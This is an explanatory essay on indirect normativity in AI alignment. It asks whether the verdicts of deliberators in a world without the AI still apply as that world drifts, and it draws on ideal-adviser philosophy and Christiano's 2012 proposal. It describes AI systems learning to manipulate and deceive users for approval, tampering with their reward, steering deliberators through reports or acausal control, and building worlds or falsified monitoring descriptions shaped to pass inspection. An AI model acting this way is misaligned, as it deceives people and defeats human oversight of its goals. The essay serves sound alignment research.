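# Are the verdicts of people in a world without the AI still relevant to the actual world?

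## Why ask people in a world without the AI, and what goes wrong as that world drifts

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. In one family of proposals, designers don't write down the AI's goal directly, but define it as whatever certain people would conclude, after thinking the matter over, in a hypothetical world where the AI never ran. These people are the deliberators, and their conclusion is the verdict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the broader strategy "indirect normativity". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) set out what he believed to be the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but said he did not think it was an adequate solution.

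Asking people in a hypothetical world without the AI is attractive because the AI cannot flatter or deceive people it can never reach. But as that world diverges from the actual one, its people face different circumstances from those in which the AI has to act.

### Why human approval makes a poor target

Many AI systems take their goals from human reactions, such as clicks, ratings, or choices between two answers. An AI can raise a score based on these reactions by doing what people already like or by changing people until they like what it does, and the score does not distinguish the two. An AI "has a reason" to change people only in the sense that a course of action that changes them scores higher, so training or planning tends to settle on it.

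Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, attribute the problem to systems that learn a goal while pursuing it, because human feedback then becomes something else to optimise. They compare such a system to a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and who can earn rewards more easily in banking than in medicine. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking the mother and is only choosing the answer that makes rewards easier to get.

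*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that can, at each step, either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at +100. After two showings the total is the same as for doing nothing, and after a third it is higher. So an AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Asking Bob for a single judgement at the end makes things worse, because his original objection is then not counted at all.

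Actual language models respond to this pressure. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Experiments with simulated users can't establish how often this happens to real ones, but real users' ratings show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and they appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set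 of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. Some of that may reflect a human wish to defer to somebody, but a system that trains on thumbs-up can't detect whether it does.

### Moving the verdict out of reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams in which arrows stand for causes. In these diagrams, an AI can have a reason to influence something for the sake of its effects only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the AI's action to its reward. With ordinary feedback, the path runs from the AI's action to a person's mind and then to the person's rating, which is the reward.

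Suppose the AI's reward depends on what people would have concluded if the AI had never acted. Its actions can't change what would have happened without it, so they can't change the verdict, even if they change the views of the people around it. The AI may be unsure of the verdict and have to estimate it, but it gains by estimating well. Researchers call a way of learning goals with this property uninfluenceable, meaning that its result depends on facts about the environment and not on what the AI does.

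Asking people in a world without the AI removes one motive for manipulation but not others. An AI might still deceive someone to get a job done if the verdict doesn't penalize the deception. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an AI whose goal depends on these verdicts still has an incentive to learn about that goal, and might even interrogate people by force.

"Without the AI" also has to mean without this particular agent. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and note that members of the British House of Commons appear to use assistants to help write speeches. A world without any of that would be stranger and harder to reason about than one missing a single new system. So the counterfactual world keeps its other AI systems, and people there still talk to them. The scheme therefore shields the deliberators from this agent, but not from the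 assistants that were already shaping them or from any near-copy the agent's makers would have released in its place.

### An AI switched on in 2030

Suppose an AI starts running in 2030, with a goal that depends on what people would conclude in the world where it did not start. 2030 is then the fork date, when the counterfactual world separates from the actual one. By 2040 the actual world contains a great many digital minds, which the AI's inventions made cheap to build, but nobody in the counterfactual world has ever built one. Legislatures in the actual world must decide the legal standing of digital minds, including whether they can own property and whether their owners may delete them.

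The first half of this example is plausible. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median respondent put the chance that digital minds exist by 2030 at 20%, and by 2040 at 40%. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. The survey required a digital mind to have experiences, whereas Shiller counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they experience anything. These forecasts make the second half of the example less plausible, since people in a world without one particular AI might well build digital minds anyway. The example assumes they don't so that the difference between the worlds is easy to see.

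People in 2030 would also bring existing ideas about AI personhood to the question. In September 2026, the Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that an AI is not a person and cannot serve as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They argue partly that today's neural networks have the wrong architecture to be conscious, and that frontier systems increasingly work as swarms, which makes it hard to find a person in them.

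Two things can go wrong when the AI of 2040 consults the forked world. The first is that the forked world may have faced different problems. Its people may have spent the decade on a pension crisis and a dispute over fisheries, and reached careful, perhaps excellent, conclusions about both. But they would have reached none about digital minds, because they had no reason to think about them.

The other problem is staleness, which remains even if somebody asks the right question. Deliberators who know the world only up to 2030 lack the facts, concepts and experience that came later. They might accept Hoel and Aguirre's argument from architecture and be right about the machines of 2030, but their conclusion might not hold for the digital minds of 2040, which could run on a different architecture.

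Missing facts are easier to supply than missing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people build their preferences by dealing with things and with one another, and do not simply look them up. It concludes that aligning an AI to a snapshot of someone's preferences risks misrepresenting that person's longer-term commitments and values. If preferences form this way, someone who has never met a digital mind may have no settled view of digital minds for a deliberation to uncover. But ten years of living beside digital minds that an AI designed to be likeable, or easy to ignore, is the sort of experience the scheme was meant to keep out of the verdict. Whether the deliberators' inexperience is a handicap or a protection depends on how one judges such experience.

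### Four design choices

The designers of the 2030 AI have to decide when to take the snapshot, the record of the deliberators and their knowledge from which the deliberation starts. A snapshot from 2030 records people whom this AI has never influenced, but it is ten years old by 2040. A snapshot from 2039 records people who know digital minds at first hand, but they have also lived with the AI for nine years, so it may have influenced their views, as in Bob's case. An early snapshot doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Carroll and colleagues consider what happens if Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the AI records his preferences. The AI then keeps him believing them, and steers him back if he happens to stop.

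They must also decide whether history continues in the counterfactual world. The deliberators might think, for a day or a thousand years, with only what they knew in 2030. Or history might continue without the AI, so that by 2040, when people answer, there have been ten more years of science, argument and births. Letting history continue keeps general knowledge more current, but it also gives the two worlds time to diverge, so their problems can match less well. It also requires the AI to estimate a decade of history that never took place, which is much harder than estimating what some known people would say.

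A report is any information about the actual world that reaches the deliberators after the fork date. For the digital minds, it could be a thick file of engineering documents, court records and interviews, or just a question. Even a question conveys information, because people who have never heard of digital minds learn that somebody built them when they are asked about the legal standing of such minds. Fixing the mismatch of problems therefore tends to require at least one small message from the actual world, unless the deliberators thought of the question themselves.

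The last choice is whether the verdict should be an answer to one question, a reward function that an AI can maximise, or a rule for ranking outcomes. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano contrasts two versions of such a goal: how good one would judge a whole possible world to be after idealised reflection, and how good one would judge a single action. He suggests that actions may be easier to judge, since worlds are massive and complex while "actions are close to home". That advantage shrinks for deliberators whose knowledge stops in 2030, because they would be judging actions in a world they have never seen, such as granting a licence to a firm of digital lawyers in 2040.

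A general rule holds up better as the world changes. People can endorse "Protect whatever can suffer" without knowing what the world will be like in 2040, because the AI can apply the rule to the facts as it finds them. But they have to foresee the kinds of cases the rule will cover. "One vote for each mind" might look fair to people who have never considered a mind that its owner can copy a million times just before an election.

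### What a report lets back in

The dilemma that runs through all of these schemes fits on one line:

AI's action → actual events → report → verdict

If the deliberators learn nothing about actual events, the AI has no way to steer their conclusions, but they also know nothing about the world in 2040. If they do learn about actual events, they are learning about a world the AI has been acting on for ten years, so its actions can change their verdict.

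The AI can influence the verdict without anyone lying. Suppose it would be far easier for the AI to satisfy a verdict that digital minds have no claims on anyone. It can then make sure that the digital minds of 2040 are docile and dull, so that an accurate report about them leads people to that verdict. If the AI also has a say in which true facts go into the file, it has a second way to influence the result.

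Some of this dependence is proper. If the digital minds really cannot suffer, the verdict should reflect that, even if an AI built them that way. The harm comes when the report changes the deliberators' standard as well as the facts they are judging. If the deliberators fix a rule in advance, they can use it to rank a world of contented digital minds against a world of numb ones and a world with none, so the AI gains nothing by creating the kind of mind that would be judged leniently. They lose this protection if they answer only after reading about the minds that happen to exist. The dilemma therefore depends on the kind of verdict as much as on the flow of reports.

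Isolating the deliberators has its own drawback. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues' framework, an AI whose goal follows the counterfactual may ignore a correction that people actually make if they would not have made it in the counterfactual. Suppose that in 2040 a laboratory shows that the digital minds feel pain, and the actual legislature votes to protect them. In the forked world, neither the experiment nor the vote happened, so an AI that takes its goal from that world has no reason to treat the vote as a correction to that goal.

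Partial reports fall somewhere in between, and how much they help depends on their subject. The AI could hardly tamper with astronomical measurements, since it can do little to affect the stars, but those measurements would be almost useless for deciding whether a digital mind may own a house.

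## Ideal advisers in moral philosophy: advice for their situation or for ours

Moral philosophers met part of this dilemma decades ago, when they asked what makes something good for a particular person. The simplest answer is that a thing is good for you if you want it, but people often want things out of ignorance. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants to drink from a glass because he believes it contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Many philosophers therefore looked to what a person would want if he knew more and reasoned better. They call this improved version of the person an ideal adviser. Like the deliberators in the world without the AI, the adviser reaches conclusions that determine what somebody in other circumstances should aim at.

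### How the "if" can spoil the answer

An early form of the theory runs like this:

x is good for A if and only if A would want x if A were fully informed.

The man with the glass has a good reason to find out what is in it. But if he were fully informed he would already know, so he wouldn't want to find out, and the definition implies that finding out would do him no good. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) explains that people have some reasons only because they fall short of the ideal, so their ideal selves don't share them.

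This mistake is an instance of the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope described in 1978. Any definition of the form "D is true if and only if Q would be true if P were true" is at risk of it, because making P true may change whether D or Q is true. Here P is that the man is fully informed, Q is that he wants to check the glass, and D is that checking would be good for him. Being fully informed would remove the ignorance that makes checking good for him.

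Even a conversation with an adviser can change what someone wants. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes a Ms. Introvert who gets lonely if she talks to nobody for too long but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. She is lonely now and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. Suppose someone defines her reasons as whatever she would feel moved to do after talking things over with a wise adviser. After that talk she would have had enough company and wouldn't want to call anyone, so the definition wrongly implies that she has no reason to call.

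Relying on the verdicts of people in a world without the AI can lead to the same mistake, the conditional fallacy, with a whole society in place of the man with the glass. Suppose the designers of the 2030 AI define a good policy on digital minds as whatever people in the forked world would want for themselves in 2040. Those people have no digital minds, so they may want nothing done, or may only want to make sure that nobody builds any. This mismatch of problems arises because supposing that the AI never started also removes the digital minds the policy is about.

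### Advice instead of example

Peter Railton's repair keeps the adviser and changes the question. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls the informed self A+ and asks what A+ would want the ordinary self to want:

x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want x, supposing that A+ were in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though he knows how little Lonnie likes them. The repair also deals with the glass of petrol. A+ knows what is in the glass and doesn't need to check it, but he would want a man who doesn't know to check.

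Michael Smith distinguished following an adviser's example from taking the adviser's advice. In his case, which Tubert retells, a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player followed that example and walked over, she would hit her opponent. A rational adviser who knew about her temper would tell her to leave the court and calm down. Smith has since abandoned important parts of the theory around this case, but *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) still treats the ideal self as an adviser.

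The forked world can set an equally bad example. Its people might sensibly ban building digital minds, since they have none and foresee trouble. If the actual legislature copied that ban in 2040, the ban would settle nothing about the minds already running and might drive their owners to hide them. So the designers should have the AI ask the deliberators "What should people in the actual world do, given that they already live among a great many digital minds?" rather than "What do you want?" Moving from one adviser to many seems manageable. Southwood proposes an advice model for contractualism, the family of theories that derives moral principles from what people would agree to under suitable conditions.

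### What the adviser has to know

Lonnie-Plus gives good advice because he knows that Lonnie is dehydrated. Railton stipulates that A+ has full information about A's body, abilities, history and surroundings. A definition doesn't have to explain how A+ gets this information, but designers who specify a deliberation for an AI have to say how the deliberators learn the facts. Deliberators in a 2030 snapshot would need a report on the actual world, and that report would be a channel for influencing them. They would not need one if they already lived in the actual world, as in a proposal that Christiano made in 2021.

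The report can be short. Kate Manne, whose theory Hyun criticises, suggests that an adviser could tell the man only that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks, and ask whether he would like to know more. He would then want to check, because the adviser has raised the question without answering it. Hyun accepts this reply for the glass, but it can't help Ms. Introvert, because even a short talk exhausts her. The AI's designers could likewise tell the deliberators only that there are now minds that their owners can copy, and ask what else they would need to know before laying down a rule. That gives the AI less material to work with than a long report would, although somebody still has to answer the deliberators' questions.

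Perfect knowledge wouldn't prevent others from influencing an adviser's verdicts either. On Railton's account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. A forged letter couldn't deceive Lonnie-Plus, but a hotelier who wanted to sell bottled water could still change what he wishes for Lonnie by turning up the heating, much as the AI could make digital minds docile. Railton also holds that something is good for a person at a given moment only if the facts that make it good exist at that moment, so his definition allows a verdict to become out of date.

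The adviser must also decide which of the actual person's desires to accept as part of the circumstances. For Tubert, this depends on whether a desire is based on reasoning from other desires. Suppose someone wants to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. An adviser who knows that the bus goes elsewhere can disregard the desire to take it. But if someone simply wakes up wanting to be at the beach, there is no reasoning to correct, and the adviser has to take the desire as given.

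Tubert did not have manipulative AI in mind, and her rule would exclude the effects of deception but not those of conditioning. Suppose that by 2040 many people oppose legal protection for digital minds because the AI has falsely told them that such minds can't suffer. The deliberators could discard that opposition because it rests on a false belief. But suppose instead that ten years of pleasant service have given people a taste for owning digital minds. That taste doesn't rest on a false belief, so under Tubert's rule the deliberators would have to respect it. To discard it too, they would need to know where it came from and whether people would have it without the AI.

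Even a well-informed adviser can misread the question. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, gives the example of a man whose strongest wish is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. His informed self shares this wish, but judges "stupider" by comparison with his own greatly improved mind. Asked what he would want in the ordinary man's place, he would want to die, although the ordinary man has lost no intelligence. The philosopher Liz Harman suggested tying the wish to the ordinary man's level of intelligence. The post instead proposes that the adviser reason on the hypothesis that he is, and always has been, the ordinary man. Railton had anticipated this kind of problem, which he compared in a footnote to the way sampling people's preferences can alter them.

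Words such as "now" and "us" could cause the same confusion in a verdict about digital minds. Suppose the deliberators of the forked world conclude, cautiously, that there should be no more digital minds than there are now. In their world there are none, so an AI that applied the rule literally would have to delete every digital mind in the actual world. Harman's fix would tie "now" to the actual world of 2040. The AI could fill in the number itself, but the deliberators would need a report of that number to tell whether they would endorse the resulting rule.

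### Whether the adviser still speaks for anyone

In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that even if an adviser has all the facts and understands the question, the adviser's conclusions may have no authority over the person they are for. In an example from Norlin's (1995) review of her article, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how this feels to them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what the empathetic adviser wants for her, as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

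Railton's repair also relies on the adviser's goodwill. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that what John wants his neighbour to do may suit only John. If the informed self and the actual self have different goals, what the informed self wants the actual self to do could likewise suit only the informed self, and the theory doesn't specify how the adviser should adjust his wishes to fit someone else's life. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the definition of a person's good circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for the other person.

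This worry is more serious for a forked world than for Lonnie, whose adviser is at least a version of himself. After ten years, the forked world contains children who were never born in the actual one, and its adults have made different friends and joined different political parties. They might consider the actual world's problems as conscientiously as a good judge considers strangers' cases, or they might treat them as a puzzle about people who mean nothing to them.

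Rosati herself allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. Its reactions can carry authority if they address the concerns that made someone seek a better-informed view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what moves her, so an adviser can speak for the person she hopes to become. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knows only as much as the actual person could know would change much less. This last reply seems the most useful for the AI's designers, who can choose how long the deliberation lasts and how much the deliberators learn. A thousand years of thinking may make people unrecognisable to those they advise, but a week would not.

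The other objection is that no adviser could compare very different lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable", and Rosati reaches a similar conclusion. Full information about a life seems to include knowing what it is like to live it. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument around two ways of getting that knowledge. An adviser might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then memories of the earlier lives would affect how the adviser experienced the later ones. Or the adviser might forget each life before starting the next, but then the judgements would come from separate points of view and may contradict one another.

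The replies that gwern collects mostly lower the standard. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and use points to settle ties, and he accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa doubts that an adviser has to take up the viewpoint of a life to judge it, and gwern rejects the premise that the adviser must never err, since a demand that strict would defeat any moral theory. These replies are convincing for ordinary choices, because people manage to choose between careers they haven't tried. A rough ranking is riskier for an AI that searches millions of possible outcomes for the highest-ranked one, because that outcome may be badly overrated.

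Deliberators with a 2030 snapshot have lived only one of the lives they must compare. They could live alongside simulated digital minds for ten years before answering, but somebody would have to design those minds and decide how likeable to make them.

### Hypothetical selves and invisible observers

David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in 2005, in a passage that gwern quotes. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. So if an adviser's wishes are what make something good, it is hard to see why the adviser should be well informed. Railton can answer that facts about Lonnie make something good for him, and the adviser only registers those facts. Designers who define an AI's goal as "whatever the deliberators conclude" can't give this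 answer. By that goal, a stale verdict isn't mistaken, and the AI has no reason to look for a fresher one. Staleness is an error only if the deliberators are supposed to find out something that doesn't depend on their conclusions, such as what would be good for people in 2040.

In an essay on idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any hypothetical self has the final say. He imagines a "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the ordinary Joe can't understand. The ordinary Joe would prefer happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien, and Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which is true. Someone might also end up with quite different values depending on the order in which he reads the same books and meets the same people.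 Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are candidate advisers, and that actual people have to choose how far to defer to them.

If the order of reading affects the verdict, an AI that compiles a report could steer the verdict even when every page is true and nothing is missing. Railton conceded in 1986 that it was "a big 'if'" whether the order of learning makes no difference in the end. Designers could test this by running the deliberation several times with the pages in different orders. If the verdicts differed, the designers would at least know not to rely on any one of them.

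The adviser Carlsmith trusts most is a more modest one, a ghost of himself that he sometimes imagines. It has unlimited patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and can see other people's lives as vividly as his own. It can also change things and replay history, and he assumes that none of this has any moral significance. He trusts the ghost more because it isn't much cleverer than he is. When he imagines ghosts that copy themselves and build a civilization, he defers to them at first, but he becomes less confident in them as they become harder to understand.

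A ghost like this would avoid much of the dilemma. It stays close enough to the actual person to keep its authority, and its knowledge never goes out of date. The AI could still arrange what the ghost sees, but the ghost could replay the decade without the AI and see which of people's tastes the AI had produced. An ordinary report describes only what happened, so to match the ghost, it would also need someone's estimate of what would have happened without the AI.

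Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper comparing an AI to a child choosing a career, finds the same tension within one person. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers X, who isn't poor. If X became poor, X would put spending before saving, but X now believes the opposite. The AI might follow the preference X would have when poor, but that could depend on whether X became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment, and the AI might influence which of these happens. Or the AI might follow X's present opinion, and X might end up poor and railing against the views X held when richer. Armstrong discards only a third kind of preference, one based on a factual mistake, such as X's plan to ask a personal accountant how poor people should save.

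The post adds an option that Railton's and Smith's advisers don't supply. Armstrong suggests that if it is unclear what people's preferences would amount to in some situation, that may be a reason to avoid the situation altogether. He means morally ambiguous situations, and doesn't object to a future that is merely unfamiliar, such as one with spaceships and today's morality. An AI that followed this advice from 2030 might have held back the inventions that made digital minds cheap. By 2040 the advice comes too late, because the minds already exist and deleting them is one of the things people disagree about.

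## Christiano's 2012 proposal: a sealed deliberation that receives nothing

Paul Christiano's April 2012 proposal specifies who the ideal adviser is and where the advising happens, which theories of ideal advisers rarely do. The adviser is a model of one particular person, who works in a hypothetical environment with an infinitely powerful computer and never receives news from the actual world. The AI's goal depends on what that person eventually concludes there.

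### One recorded person and an unlimited computer

The designers record a real person, for instance with brain scans. They then define H, a mathematical model of how that person responds to sights and sounds, as the simplest program that fits the recordings. No real computer could search all possible programs to find H, but the designers can define it without building it. In the same way, "the number of primes with fewer than a million digits" defines a number, although nobody knows it.

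The proposal next defines T, an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory. The textbook definition of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) would suffice, as would a formal specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. H works with T for as long as the task takes and then returns a result.

In a discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012) on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagined someone kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would soon create a very pleasant place to work, and could also create colleagues by copying himself or reconstructing people from simulations of worlds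 like Earth.

If the designers of the 2030 AI used this scheme, their snapshot would be the recording, made before the AI started. The scheme would include no outside history after that point. H's community might live through a million years of its own history, but it would learn nothing about what happened on Earth after 2030.

### Why the AI never has to run it

An AI with this goal can estimate the result of the deliberation instead of carrying it out, much as anyone can tell that the product of two huge odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. Christiano argued that such an AI could have well-founded beliefs about its goal without understanding the goal's exact form. If people can work out that H would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as they do can work it out too, and will avoid torturing anyone.

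A commenter in the thread objected to the last step. Suppose the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The definition of H then begins with a search for the data that match the code. The goal is mathematically the same, and people can still predict that H would condemn torture, but the AI can't work this out from the definition, so defining a goal precisely doesn't always make it usable. The reply was that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their models, or simply ask them. The critic doubted that it would know what to ask. That doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2012, because language models learn a great deal about what people would say about torture before anyone gives them a goal.

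The answers people give the AI in 2040 are only evidence about H, so talking them into a convenient opinion would just make that evidence less reliable.

Other readers worried about what the AI would do while it was still unsure of H's answer. It might "eat the universe" for the computing power to work that answer out, or destroy much of value before it learned what was valuable. Another commenter thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to do it without wrecking anything. That depends on whether its early guesses about H are good enough for it to recognize what counts as damage.

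### Keeping the AI out of the deliberation

Christiano expected H to return something simpler than a goal. The process, he wrote, "just outputs a number, which the AI tries to control." Although the number follows from a mathematical definition, Christiano thought the AI could control it because H's community could simulate the AI, watch how it behaves and set the number accordingly.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, worried that the AI might use "acausal control" to make H return something easy to maximise. Such control works through logical correlation, with no signal passing between the AI and H, and is a separate problem from an AI manipulating people through causal channels. Wei Dai at first thought this possibility was a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

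Vladimir Nesov, another participant, answered that the AI doesn't control the program if the program takes no input from it. He concluded that the program should take no input at all and return its result blindly. He called this a reverse AI-box problem, because the deliberators are in the box and must keep the AI out, whereas the ordinary problem is to stop an AI from talking its way out of confinement. He added that H's community shouldn't run the AI inside the simulation either, but he thought this no different from the general rule against running any dangerous AI there. Wei Dai conceded that point.

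Christiano was less strict, saying that once the deliberators were powerful enough, they would let the AI in, because that was how they would control it. Nesov then argued that the AI should control how much value the world contains, since producing value is its job, but should have no control over the simulated researchers who define what value is. Wei Dai suspected that this separation was only a safety heuristic. The AI would be maximising the same function whether the researchers handed it over or evaluated it themselves inside the simulation and returned the score, so researchers who understood enough theory might decide to relax the separation.

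Nesov's rule works well against ordinary persuasion. The designers can guarantee that H never hears from the AI by defining T with no connection to the actual world, but they can't guarantee that H's community won't simulate the AI, because a computer that can run any program can run the AI.

### A rule that meets the world later

A community that has heard nothing since 2030 seems unlikely to be much use in 2040. The best defence of the sealed design is that the deliberators don't need to know which world is the actual one. They can return a rule, f, that takes a description of any world w and gives it a score, f(w). The actual world comes in only when the AI applies the rule, and by then the deliberation is over. The version of Christiano's goal in Arbital that judges whole worlds has this shape. The AI then picks the action with the highest expected score:

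choose the action a that maximises the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | a) × f(w)

P(w | a) is the AI's estimate of how likely action a is to lead to world w.

Suppose H's community returns this rule:

f(w) = (minds in w that live well) − 3 × (minds in w that suffer)

In 2040 there are 100 million digital minds, and the AI has to choose between supporting a law that protects them and leaving their owners to do as they like. Unrestricted use would make services so cheap that 30 million more humans would live well, but the digital minds would suffer, if they can feel anything. Under the law they would live well, again if they can feel anything. Minds that feel nothing count for nothing. In millions, and leaving out everyone whose life is the same either way, the scores are:

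| | Digital minds can feel | Digital minds can't feel |
|---|---|---|
| Owners do as they like | 30 − 3 × 100 = −270 | 30 |
| The law protects digital minds | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that digital minds can feel, leaving the owners alone has an expected score of 30 − 300p and the law has an expected score of 100p. The law has the higher expected score whenever p is above 7.5%.

H's community could have written this rule without suspecting that anyone would build a digital mind. Ten years of lobbying can't change the 3 to a 2. Discoveries can still change what the AI does. If a laboratory shows in 2040 that digital minds feel pain, p rises to nearly 1 and the AI supports the law, even though H never hears about the experiment. A vote by the actual legislature still wouldn't correct the goal.

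### Concepts that stop fitting

The rule depends on H's community being able to say what a mind is and how to count minds. In 2030 they might count one mind for each living brain, or one for each continuous stream of experience, and for humans the two methods would give nearly the same count. By 2040 the methods might give very different counts because of digital minds. If a company runs one digital mind on a thousand machines, pauses it overnight and starts forty copies in the morning, that could be one mind, forty or a thousand, depending on the method.

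Stuart Armstrong uses the term concept extrapolation for the general task of extending a concept sensibly to situations that differ from those in which someone learned it. A podcast interview with him, AXRP episode *18* (2022), gives the examples of "mass" once physicists learn special relativity and "hot dog" when somebody produces a new combination of sausage and bread. The old and new concepts of mass agree almost perfectly for slow objects, so someone who studied only slow objects would have no reason to choose between them. H's community is in a similar position with "mind". Its rule could work perfectly for every case it knows and still have two readings that disagree by a factor of a thousand in 2040.

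The community could try to avoid such words by writing f in the language of physics, with a procedure for finding minds in an arrangement of particles. But then f would depend on the physics of 2030. If later physicists replaced that theory, somebody would have to decide what in the new theory corresponds to the old particles before the AI could apply f.

### Questions nobody raised

Another flaw in the example rule is that each mind that lives well adds one point, however simple its life is. An AI that maximises f could fill warehouses with trillions of tiny, contented minds, whose points would outweigh everything that happens to eight billion humans. People who had never thought about such minds would have had no reason to guard against this. The AI can exploit this flaw without influencing anyone, because it only has to search for worlds with high scores.

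One fix is to replace the formula with a program. The deliberators have unlimited computing power, so f could create a fresh group of deliberators for each world w, let them explore w for a thousand years, and return their score. Nobody would have to foresee what w contains, because each group would see the warehouses for itself. But w would then be an enormous report to the deliberators. Although the AI can't change how the program works, it can choose which world they inspect, and what they find there may change their minds.

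Armstrong describes the danger in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 post that Christiano's proposal inspired. He imagines an evil AI that is allowed only to design future worlds and present them honestly for inspection. It could design a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The inspector might find such a world confusing at first, then notice patterns that seem to clarify his own values, and spend years on insights that the AI planted for him. His methods of inspection are much simpler than a whole universe, so the AI has plenty of room to hide the suffering.

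A search through all possible worlds for the highest score could find a siren world even if nobody designed one, because siren worlds are among the possible worlds. It would more probably find what Armstrong calls a marketing world, which has no hidden evil but in which everything is shaped to pass inspection. In a comment, he compares a superintelligence that looks after independent, happy people with one that controls human-like puppets. The second will probably score higher because it can make its puppets display whatever the inspectors want to see.

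By controlling the world, the AI partly controls the people who define value if f is a panel of inspectors, but has no control over them if f is a fixed formula. Nesov's two kinds of control are therefore separate only with the formula. The panel can still be more reliable than a formula in ordinary cases, because an AI that isn't searching for seductive worlds is unlikely to stumble on one.

Armstrong's remedies therefore limit the search. The AI could pick at random among worlds that the inspectors find acceptable, or choose only among the outcomes of a few realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible worlds, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. A bill on digital minds with 25 disputed clauses would fit this limit. Armstrong adds that no option should involve an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval, and by 2040 that may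 be hard to check.

### Someone has to describe the world

Somebody has to describe the actual world in the right terms before a formula or a panel can score it. The AI has sensor readings, court records and the digital minds' own complaints, but f needs the number of minds that suffer. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought it impossible to write a self-contained abstract map of the world in advance, and said that "the process of making observations has to be part of the solution."

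If the AI's goal is a high value of f for the world as it really is, a false description doesn't help, because it would only mislead the AI itself. But if the designers can't define that goal directly, and instead have the AI maximise the score of a description that a monitoring office compiles, the AI can raise the score by changing the description. It might train digital minds not to complain, or persuade the office that the minds' complaints are a figure of speech. H's verdict would stay as it was in 2030, but the AI would have regained much of its influence over how the verdict applies.

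Human translators in 2040 would have lived with the AI for ten years, so they wouldn't be independent of it. H's community could write the translation procedure into f instead, but would then have to foresee the sensors, the records and the new kinds of mind. Asking the translators a narrower question would leave the AI less room to influence their answer. "Does this machine have the following structure?" is safer than "Is this machine suffering?", but asking it helps only if the deliberators knew which structures matter.

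### What more thinking can and can't supply

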